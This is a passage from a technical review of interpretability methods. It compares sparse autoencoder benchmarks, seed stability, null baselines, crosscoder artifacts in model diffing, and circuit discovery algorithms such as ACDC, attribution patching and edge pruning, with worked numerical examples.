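Shi and colleagues warn that figures from different tests of SAEs do not measure a common recovery rate. A reader might conclude from Korznikov and colleagues that SAEs miss over 90% of features, and from an F1 of 0.88 or 0.97 on *SynthSAEBench* that they nearly work, but the two tests differ in almost every respect.

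| | Korznikov and colleagues, long-tailed test | *SynthSAEBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Average features active | 20 | 34 |
| Typical cosine similarity to nearest feature | About 0.36 | About 0.15 |
| Frequency of rarest features | 1 in 316,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Relationships between features | None | Trees and correlations |
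| Main score | Share of all features with a match above 0.8 | Average over 4,096 latents |

The features overlap much more in the smaller test, which has 100 dimensions, than in *SynthSAEBench*. Suppose someone looks for a feature by measuring the activation's component along its direction. If k other features are active with equal strength in d dimensions, they add noise with a standard deviation of about √(k/d) times the feature's own strength. That is 0.45 in the smaller test and 0.21 in *SynthSAEBench*. On an average example in the smaller test, about 40 inactive features would look at least as strong as a typical active one, which is twice the number of active features. In *SynthSAEBench*, only about one inactive feature would look that strong in every 60 examples. Overlap makes recovery harder, but TopK still learned nearly all the directions when the features were equally common.

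The scores can also differ for the same dictionary. A dictionary that perfectly matched 4,096 of the 16,384 features would have an MCC of 1, but a recovery rate of 25% under the rule used by Korznikov and colleagues. If every match had a cosine similarity of 0.78, the MCC would be 0.78 and the recovery rate at their cut-off would be 0%. *SynthSAEBench* also penalizes missed rare features less, because an SAE can get a perfect score by learning only the most common quarter of the features.

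How SAEs rank on such a test also depends partly on how they were trained. On *SynthSAEBench*, Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were the worst of the four kinds they tested, with an average best-match similarity of 0.31 at an L0 of 20, compared with 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs were the best of the five kinds they tested, which did not include plain TopK. The two studies used different matching scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted their training to the benchmark, including by adding a loss that revives dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs. Either difference could have contributed to the conflicting results.

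### Whether the results apply to real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a best case for SAEs, because its features are directions that add up linearly, as SAEs assume. They argue that an SAE that fails even here is unlikely to work on a real model. Nonlinear features could not explain such a failure. Korznikov and colleagues make a similar argument about their independent features. They expect recovery to be harder with real features, which are correlated.

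This argument works only if the test is no harder than a real model in other ways, and the smaller test may be harder. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and random directions in that space would overlap as much as those in the 100-dimensional test only if there were more than 10⁶⁰ of them. Real features are probably not random directions, and related ones may overlap more, but a recovery rate of 7–9% could still be too pessimistic. The overlap in *SynthSAEBench* is more realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that it matches the overlap among about a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

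Other differences could make features harder to recover from real models. Some features may not be single directions, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge, and real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to simulate. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how often they occur or how strongly they are related, so nobody can set these values correctly in a synthetic test. Failing a reasonably realistic test is therefore a good reason to distrust a method, while passing is a much weaker reason to trust it.

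There is some evidence that results carry over. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five patterns that appear both in *SynthSAEBench* and in SAEs trained on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on measures of latent quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs do the opposite.
- Supervised probes detect features better than SAEs do.
- A higher L0 trades precision for recall.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.

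These are patterns and rankings, not recovery rates. Researchers knew about them before the benchmark existed, and its designers deliberately included features that cause known difficulties. A new prediction that later proved correct on a real model would be stronger evidence.

Attempts to carry new results over to language models have been less successful. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK recovered by far the most features on their simplified data, but on Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with partly frozen random weights scored about as well as fully trained ones. They conclude that TopK's advantage came from the simplified data. Claude's new encoder seems to break on language models at the setting Chanin first tried, and at gentler settings Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. Chanin suspects that many of Claude's gains are specific to this one set of artificial features and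 plans to test them on several others.

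## Testing a dictionary learned from a real model

The main checks on a dictionary trained on a real model are repeated runs, null baselines, and a test of whether the scores are reliable. A dictionary used to compare two models needs a further check, because some training methods make shared features look new. These tests are better at exposing arbitrary or invented latents than at counting missed features.

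### Retraining with other seeds

The random seed sets an SAE's starting weights, so retraining with a new seed restarts the search from a different point. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They computed the best one-to-one pairing between the two SAEs' latents, once from the encoders' directions and once from the decoders'. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared 30%.

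Some of the latents that did not reappear were interpretable, so each run misses some interpretable latents that another run finds. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it activated. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.10 and responded to something else. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run, and each extra seed reduced this share by less than the one before.

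*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, seems to contradict this. It reported that standard SAEs trained on GPT-2 small with different seeds learned similar features. Its measure was looser because it compared only decoder directions and took each latent's best match instead of pairing latents one-to-one.

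The looser measure probably explains little of the disagreement, because Paulo and Belrose tried both ways of matching on their own SAEs and got almost the same share. The type of SAE matters more. Braun and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, while the 42% and 30% figures come from TopK SAEs. When Paulo and Belrose compared types on GPT-2, the SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more. Overlap fell with more latents or a higher k, and rose with longer training.

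The training objective also affects whether SAEs learn similar features from different seeds. When Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of its activations, the features differed considerably across seeds. Adding a loss for the activations in later layers made them similar again. Many sets of features can apparently produce the same output, and the extra loss rules some of them out.

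### What the unstable latents are

Two runs can't show whether a particular latent is reliable, because one match could be luck. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% of them did. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table shows some of their results for different types of SAE.

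| SAE type | Latents active per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

Removing stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing unstable ones, which barely changed either. Unstable latents activate less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% of those for stable latents.

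This is reassuring for someone who wants to explain the model's typical behaviour, but less so for an auditor looking for something rare, because a latent that matters on only a few unusual inputs would also have little effect on average.

Unstable latents from different runs may describe the same part of activation space in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different small sets of directions in a plane can reconstruct any combination of the features in it, so the plane is identifiable but the individual features are not.

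In GPT-2, the subspace that best fitted one run's unstable latents fitted those of other runs nearly as well. However, its effective dimension is around 60% of the full activation space (compared with 80% for stable latents), so even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a random direction's squared length. The researchers say that the plane experiment shows a possible cause but does not prove that it accounts for every unstable latent.

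More training doesn't solve the problem. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### How many seeds to use, and what stability can hide

If a latent reappears in all of n independent retrainings, we can be 95% confident that its true reappearance rate is above 0.05^(1/n). Five matches in five retrainings show only that the rate is above 55%, and showing that it is above 95% requires 59 matches in 59. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, so five retrainings of that size would take about two and a half days, and 59 would take about a month.

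A high share of stable latents can be misleading when most latents have died. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on weight size to TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M. Among latents still in use, the share found across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in one such SAE, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents remained in use, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from reaching a more suitable dictionary size, and that training a smaller SAE might achieve the same. A report on stability should give the number of shared latents as well as the percentage.

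Stable latents can also be wrong. The L1 SAEs in the table are the most stable, but in the earlier example of "animal" and "dog", the L1 penalty favours the absorbed dictionary, so every run could return the same latent for "animal without dog".

### Freezing parts of the SAE

The null baselines that Korznikov and colleagues built come in three kinds:

- A frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value, while the encoder learns when each latent activates.
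- A frozen encoder keeps the random pattern that determines which inputs activate each latent, while the decoder and the activation thresholds can learn.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random start stays at or above 0.8.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction. The interpretability test measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activations from a short description. The probing test picks the one latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession, from other examples and measures how accurately it does so. The editing test swaps latents between inputs, for example to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

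The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. On probing, the best baseline was the frozen decoder, which scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. On editing, the best baseline was the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. The 0.87 for interpretability mentioned earlier is probably also the soft-frozen decoder's score, since the main text gives that baseline 0.88.

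| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything, and interpreting a baseline's score requires knowing which of its parts were trained. Probing uses only the latents' activations, which the encoder produces. The frozen-decoder baseline has a trained encoder, so the frozen-encoder baseline is the stricter one for probing. It scores 0.14 above the 0.50 expected from guessing, compared with 0.22 above for the trained SAE, so random activation patterns account for about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

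The soft-frozen decoder is a weak null baseline because it can learn a great deal. For example, if a random start is perpendicular to a true feature, a direction made of 0.8 parts start and 0.6 parts feature satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start is extremely unlikely to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any given feature. That rules out a close match, but not a partial match good enough for editing.

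Across two models and several layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than a frozen version in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the gaps are small enough that good probing and editing scores, like good interpretability scores, are weak evidence that the features are correct. The researchers recommend training all three baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and reporting the gap on each test.

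### Randomizing the language model

Freezing the SAE tests whether a score depends on what the SAE learned. To test whether the score also depends on what the language model learned, researchers can randomize the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions, the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers of similar size. In a separate control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared.

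The random and trained models had the most similar interpretability scores at larger model sizes. A likely reason is that a random network still responds consistently to its input. If the word "dog" always enters the network as the same vector, an SAE can learn a latent that activates on "dog", and a language model can easily describe that latent. The control, which removes this consistency, scored near chance.

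The same study also measured how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens, and found a difference between trained and random models that the scores had missed. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features would. In random models, they mostly kept responding to one or a few. The study therefore does not claim that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models.

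Seed stability can also distinguish a trained model from a random one. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a normal GPT-2 and on one with random weights. For the normal model, a large share of latents was stable across a wide range of similarity cut-offs. The stable share collapsed for the random model, even though its latents could still get high interpretability scores. Stability is therefore a useful addition to interpretability scores, although the experiment covered only one small model.

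### Checking the benchmarks

A gap between a trained SAE and a baseline means little if the test is unreliable. Chanin examined the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. It includes tests of interpretability, probing and editing, as well as two based on ablation. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the gender latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether ablating the latents for one category damages that category's classifier more than the classifiers for other categories.

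Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different evaluation seeds to measure noise. Two single scores must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of these scores before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. To measure validity, Chanin built versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tests for *SynthSAEBench* and ranked 35 SAEs both by test score and by how well their directions matched the true ones (MCC).

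| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.004 | Not tested separately |
| Interpretability | 0.016 | Cannot be tested |
| Editing | 0.004 | Cannot be tested |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents ablated | 0.039 | 0.60 |

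The interpretability and editing tests have no entry for validity because they need real language, which artificial features lack. Low noise on these tests therefore shows only that their scores are repeatable.

SCR and TPP were poor measures of SAE quality. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. At SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and TPP had almost no correlation with MCC. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

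Probing was more reliable, and the version with 113 datasets was the most reliable test overall. But a mediocre dictionary can still get a near-perfect probing score. When the classifier could use 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Repeating the evaluation also misses a larger source of noise, the seed used to train the SAE. Chanin trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the versions with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different version scored best for each seed. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, the trained SAE's editing score has a standard deviation of about 0.05 across three seeds, so the soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.01 is not evidence that it is better.

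### False differences between two models

Researchers also use dictionaries to find what fine-tuning changed in a model. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of two models at once. Each latent has one activation but two decoder vectors, one for the original model and one for the fine-tuned model. If a latent's decoder vector for the original model is zero, fine-tuning appears to have introduced the feature.

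*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this reading is often wrong. For each latent, the original crosscoder's L1 penalty is the activation times the sum of the lengths of the latent's two directions. There are two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look new.

One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty's weight is 0.8. If u and v are the strengths that the crosscoder assigns to the two models, the loss is

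(1 − u)² + (0.4 − v)² + 0.8(u + v)

The loss is lowest at u = 0.6 and v = 0. The crosscoder therefore labels the feature as exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model also has it at 40% of its strength in the chat model.

The other is latent decoupling. A feature with strength 1 in both models can be represented by one shared latent, with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, or by two latents, one for each model, with the same total penalty. The objective therefore doesn't favor either solution, and the second makes one shared feature look like two exclusive ones. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

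Their diagnostic, Latent Scaling, measures how much of a suspect latent is present in each model's activations. It finds the multiple of the latent that best fits the base model's activations, does the same for the chat model, and divides the first by the second. In the shrinkage example, the latent has strength 0.6, so the multiples are 0.4/0.6 and 1/0.6, and their ratio is 0.4, the feature's true relative strength. Applying the same calculation to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows which problem occurred, because decoupling leaves the feature in the base model's reconstruction and shrinkage leaves it in the error.

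The researchers applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed. With a BatchTopK crosscoder, most of the chat-only latents passed. BatchTopK does not penalize the length of a direction, which removes the cause of shrinkage, and it limits the number of active latents, which discourages using two where one would do.

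They also checked whether these latents affect behaviour. They added chat-only latents to the base model's activations, fed the result into the later layers of the chat model, and measured the gap between its predictions and the normal chat model's. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking latents by Latent Scaling identified the important ones, but ranking them by the lengths of their directions did not.

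Other crosscoders make the opposite mistake. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a model that uses only some of its weights for each token with one that uses them all. Its results suggest that the standard objective overestimates how much two models share when their activations are very different. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) tests a variant that reserves some latents for each model. On artificial data with known concepts, this variant found more of the concepts exclusive to one model but also produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive. An auditor looking for a dangerous feature might accept the extra false positives, since Latent Scaling can screen them out but can't recover a feature the crosscoder missed.

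### What passing the tests would justify

Minder and colleagues found a chat-only latent that activates when the user states something false. Suppose it reappeared in all 59 retrainings, its scores beat the frozen and random baselines by more than the noise, and it passed Latent Scaling. A researcher could then conclude that the latent doesn't depend on a particular random seed, reflects something the model learned, and is much more prominent in the chat model. These results still wouldn't show that fine-tuning created the concept, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates on different inputs.

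These results also would not show that the latent matches a feature the model uses. Absorption and hedging can persist across any number of restarts, so the latent might still miss some kinds of false statement. Finding such a gap requires labelled examples of many kinds.

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up activation space instead of a complete list of the model's features. Two dictionaries can then disagree, like the competing explanations of the XOR network, and both still be useful, for example for flagging false statements. But the model may represent deception even if a dictionary has no latent for it, and a dictionary trained with a different seed might have one.

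## Running a circuit search and what its shortcuts cost

Researchers use circuit searches to find which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, which a dictionary doesn't show. One advantage over dictionary learning is that anyone can test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and comparing the output with the full network's.

### The problem to solve

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". The researcher pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one in which a third name, such as "Sally", replaces the second "John", so that "Mary" is no longer a better continuation than "John".

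Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges (connections from one component to a later one) in GPT-2 small. To test a circuit, they run the network on the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from the corrupted prompt. The input to each component is then the sum, over all its incoming edges, of

i·z + (1 − i)·z′

where z is the earlier component's output in the current run, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and i is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest.

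*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) treats circuit search as the optimization problem of finding the circuit below a chosen size whose predictions differ least from the full network's. The paper measures this difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. GPT-2 small has 2^32,491 subsets of edges, or about 10^9,780.

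In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study multilayer perceptrons, counting each neuron as a part. They prove that deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces its output on a single input is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. The problem is probably harder still if the circuit must work on every possible input. Finding small circuits remains hard even in shallow networks, and probably no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

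These results describe the worst case, and trained networks could be easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it.

They also identify an easier problem, which is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one edge it needs to work. The search puts the edges in any order and keeps only the first k. Keeping all of them works and keeping none fails, so for some k the circuit works with k edges and fails with k − 1. Binary search finds such a k in about 15 tests for GPT-2 small. Removing the kth edge breaks that circuit, but all its other edges could be unnecessary.

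### Removing edges one at a time

The best-known greedy search is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It has four steps:

1. Start with every edge in the circuit.
2. Visit the components in order, from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into a component, switch to the corrupted activation and measure how much the KL divergence rises.
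4. If the rise is below a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, keep it.

ACDC measures each edge's effect directly, but as a shortcut it decides on each edge only once, given the removals so far. Small increases in divergence can also add up. With a threshold of τ = 0.001, a thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.0009 would raise it by 0.9 in total, more than the 0.69 that results from picking one of the two names at random in the IOI task.

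*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a small example of how removing one part at a time fails. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. It combines the nodes by XOR, so the output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

| Nodes | Value of each |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | 0 |

v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is always x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} therefore works. Removing v₂ leaves v₃ with nothing to cancel it, removing v₃ does the same to v₂, and removing v₁ leaves an output of 0. No single node can go, yet v₁ alone is enough.

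A greedy search that starts from all six nodes finds an even larger circuit. It can remove v₆, but removing any other node changes the output, so it stops at five nodes, four of which are unnecessary. Changing the order or repeating the sweep would not help, because the search removes one node at a time and the cancelling nodes must be removed in pairs.

The same problem occurs in trained networks. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) describes a greedy search on a transformer that turns data into mathematical formulas. The search swept backwards and forwards through the layers until it could remove nothing more, but its early removals often trapped it in a local optimum. Its circuits were larger overall than those found by the paper's own method, and two of them failed on new data. Keeping extra components therefore does not guarantee a more reliable circuit.

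### Estimating every edge from one gradient

ACDC needs a separate run of the network for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects at once with edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(z′ − z) · g

where z and z′ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and g is the gradient of the chosen metric with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide everything needed to score every edge. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign.

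EAP assumes the metric changes linearly between the clean and corrupted activations, which fails badly when a component is saturated. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and the share going to the first is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the difference between their scores. If x is 6 on the clean prompt and −6 on the corrupted prompt, switching to the corrupted value lowers the share from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. But the curve is almost flat at x = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so EAP estimates the change as −12 × 0.0025, or about −0.03. A search would probably discard this edge, even though it controls almost all of the head's attention.

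Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean values. With five steps, the calculation is:

| x | Slope |
|---|---|
| −3.6 | 0.026 |
| −1.2 | 0.178 |
| 1.2 | 0.178 |
| 3.6 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.002 |
| Average | 0.082 |

The new estimate is −12 × 0.082, or −0.984, which is within about 1% of the true change. Five steps are not always enough. If x ran from −60 to 60, all five points would fall on flat parts of the curve and the estimate would be about −0.0003.

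Hanna and colleagues combined the two methods into EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the network) of the clean and corrupted prompts in five proportions, compute the gradients for each blend and average them. This takes roughly five times as much computation as EAP.

They compared the methods on six tasks, using a faithfulness scale on which 0 is the network's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is its performance on clean ones. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six. The difference was largest on tasks such as subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP gave a low score to an essential edge, from the input embeddings to the first multilayer perceptron, and kept many heads without any edges leading into them. But on IOI, with the usual metric, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits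 chosen by directly measuring each edge's effect exceeded 0.8.

### How large the gradient errors are

A straight-line estimate can also be too high if the effect rises steeply at first and then levels off. On a task about Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. Gradient estimates can therefore make unimportant edges look important, as well as miss important ones.

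In the other well-known failures, the search misses components that matter. *AtP* (2024) traces these misses to saturated attention and to cancellation between positive and negative effects. For example, suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 along one path and lowers it by 0.6 along another, for a net effect of 0.4. If the gradient estimates the second effect as −1.0, the estimated total is zero. The paper proposes recomputing the attention exactly and randomly dropping parts of the gradient calculation so that the same terms don't cancel every time.

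Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change, rather than from the component's own curvature. They therefore add a curvature correction calculated through the whole network, and can also split the change into several steps. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. IOI is the task with the names, and the factual task tests recall of facts.

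| Model and task | Gradient estimate | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well on IOI, except in one case where a single step overshoots, but it removes little of the error on factual recall. Even a small average error can include errors large enough to change which heads are in the circuit. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by its measured effect on IOI but 27th by its gradient estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. A circuit limited to the top 20 heads by gradient estimate would have left it out. The correction moved it to 12th.

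A correction that is large relative to the original estimate is also a warning. In the attention example, the one-step correction is −0.177 and the original estimate is −0.030, a ratio of about 6. The corrected estimate of −0.206 is still far from −0.995, but the ratio shows that neither estimate is reliable. Zhang and Wang suggest checking any component with a ratio above 0.3. On Pythia 410M, the components flagged by this rule made up 40% of the total and included 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

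### Backup components

Even exact measurements can miss a component if another can produce the same effect. Adolfi and colleagues describe networks in which several circuits support the same behaviour and one can take over if another fails. Suppose heads A and B each send a signal of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output is A + B, up to a maximum of 1. Ablating either head alone leaves the output at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0.

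When two heads can each do the same job, measuring their effects separately gives both a score of zero, so the search misses both. A more accurate gradient estimate would not help, because the effect of removing either head alone is zero. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first and then keeps the other, so the order of testing determines which one it reports. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order changed their results.

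EAP-IG can detect both heads because blending the prompts weakens A and B together. The output depends on each signal when both are at 0.2 or 0.4, but once they reach 0.6, the output is at its maximum and the slope is zero. Averaging over five steps gives each head a score of 0.4 (ignoring the sign).

A missed backup matters most to someone who wants to disable a behaviour, since the behaviour may survive removing the reported circuit. Testing every pair of edges in GPT-2 small would take about 528 million runs per prompt, but testing every combination of ten suspected heads takes only 1,023. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this kind of check remains feasible for large networks if the list of suspected components is short.

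### Learning which edges to keep

Edge pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' method, adjusts all the edges together. It replaces the choice between keeping and removing an edge with a number from 0 to 1, called a mask. An edge with a mask of 0.7 carries 70% of its clean activation and 30% of its corrupted one. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the KL divergence. A penalty pushes the number of edges down. At the end, masks above a cut-off such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

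Unlike EAP, this method accounts for how edges interact. Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on 200 IOI examples with varied wording, keeping about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges each time.

| Method | KL divergence | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Edge pruning also found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating logical expressions in CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model with 3.9 million edges. The circuit's accuracy was 79.25%, close to the full model's 82%. But the two gave the same answer on only 90% of the examples, so their behaviour differs more than the small gap in accuracy suggests.

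The relaxation introduces two kinds of error. Rounding can remove an edge that still contributes, such as one with a mask value of 0.4, and training can stop at a local minimum because the objective is nonconvex. The results were very consistent across random starting masks, which suggests that poor starts were not a serious problem in these experiments.

A greater risk is that the search may find a circuit the full network doesn't use, because the optimizer can search for any combination of edges that produces the right output. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by running their searches on reset networks, which lacked the trained mechanism. An earlier method that learns masks for whole components could partly reproduce the reset networks' outputs too, so Conmy and colleagues judged it somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. They did not test edge pruning, which came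 later. But Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the full model's computation.

### Regression without ablation

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which records activations on many inputs without changing them. It then predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components, using linear regression with an L1 penalty on the weights. Each nonzero weight becomes an edge in the circuit. The method needs only one forward pass per input, which makes it practical for the thousands of latents in an SAE.

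The regression is convex, so it doesn't need restarts. But its objective is only a proxy for the real problem, because it rewards predicting activations rather than reproducing the network's behaviour. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and describe the result as a map of the strongest dependencies.

The regression can add false edges and miss real ones. If two components copy a third that the regression leaves out, the earlier one predicts the later one perfectly and gets an edge to it, even though changing the earlier one would not affect the later one. The penalty also removes weak but genuine links, just as a crosscoder's L1 penalty can shrink a weak feature to zero.

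### Choices that change the answer

The researcher has to choose how to ablate. Zero ablation sets an activation to 0, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and corrupted-input ablation replaces it with its value on another prompt. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt and later layers rely on that constant. Zero ablation would make the component look essential, while the other two would show no effect. Zero can also be a value the network never produces, so the output may change simply because later layers receive unfamiliar input.

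Corrupted-input ablation avoids that problem but finds only components that behave differently on the two prompts. In IOI, a component that detects an act of giving behaves the same whether the second name is John or Sally, so the search misses it. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Two circuits are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same ablation for both.

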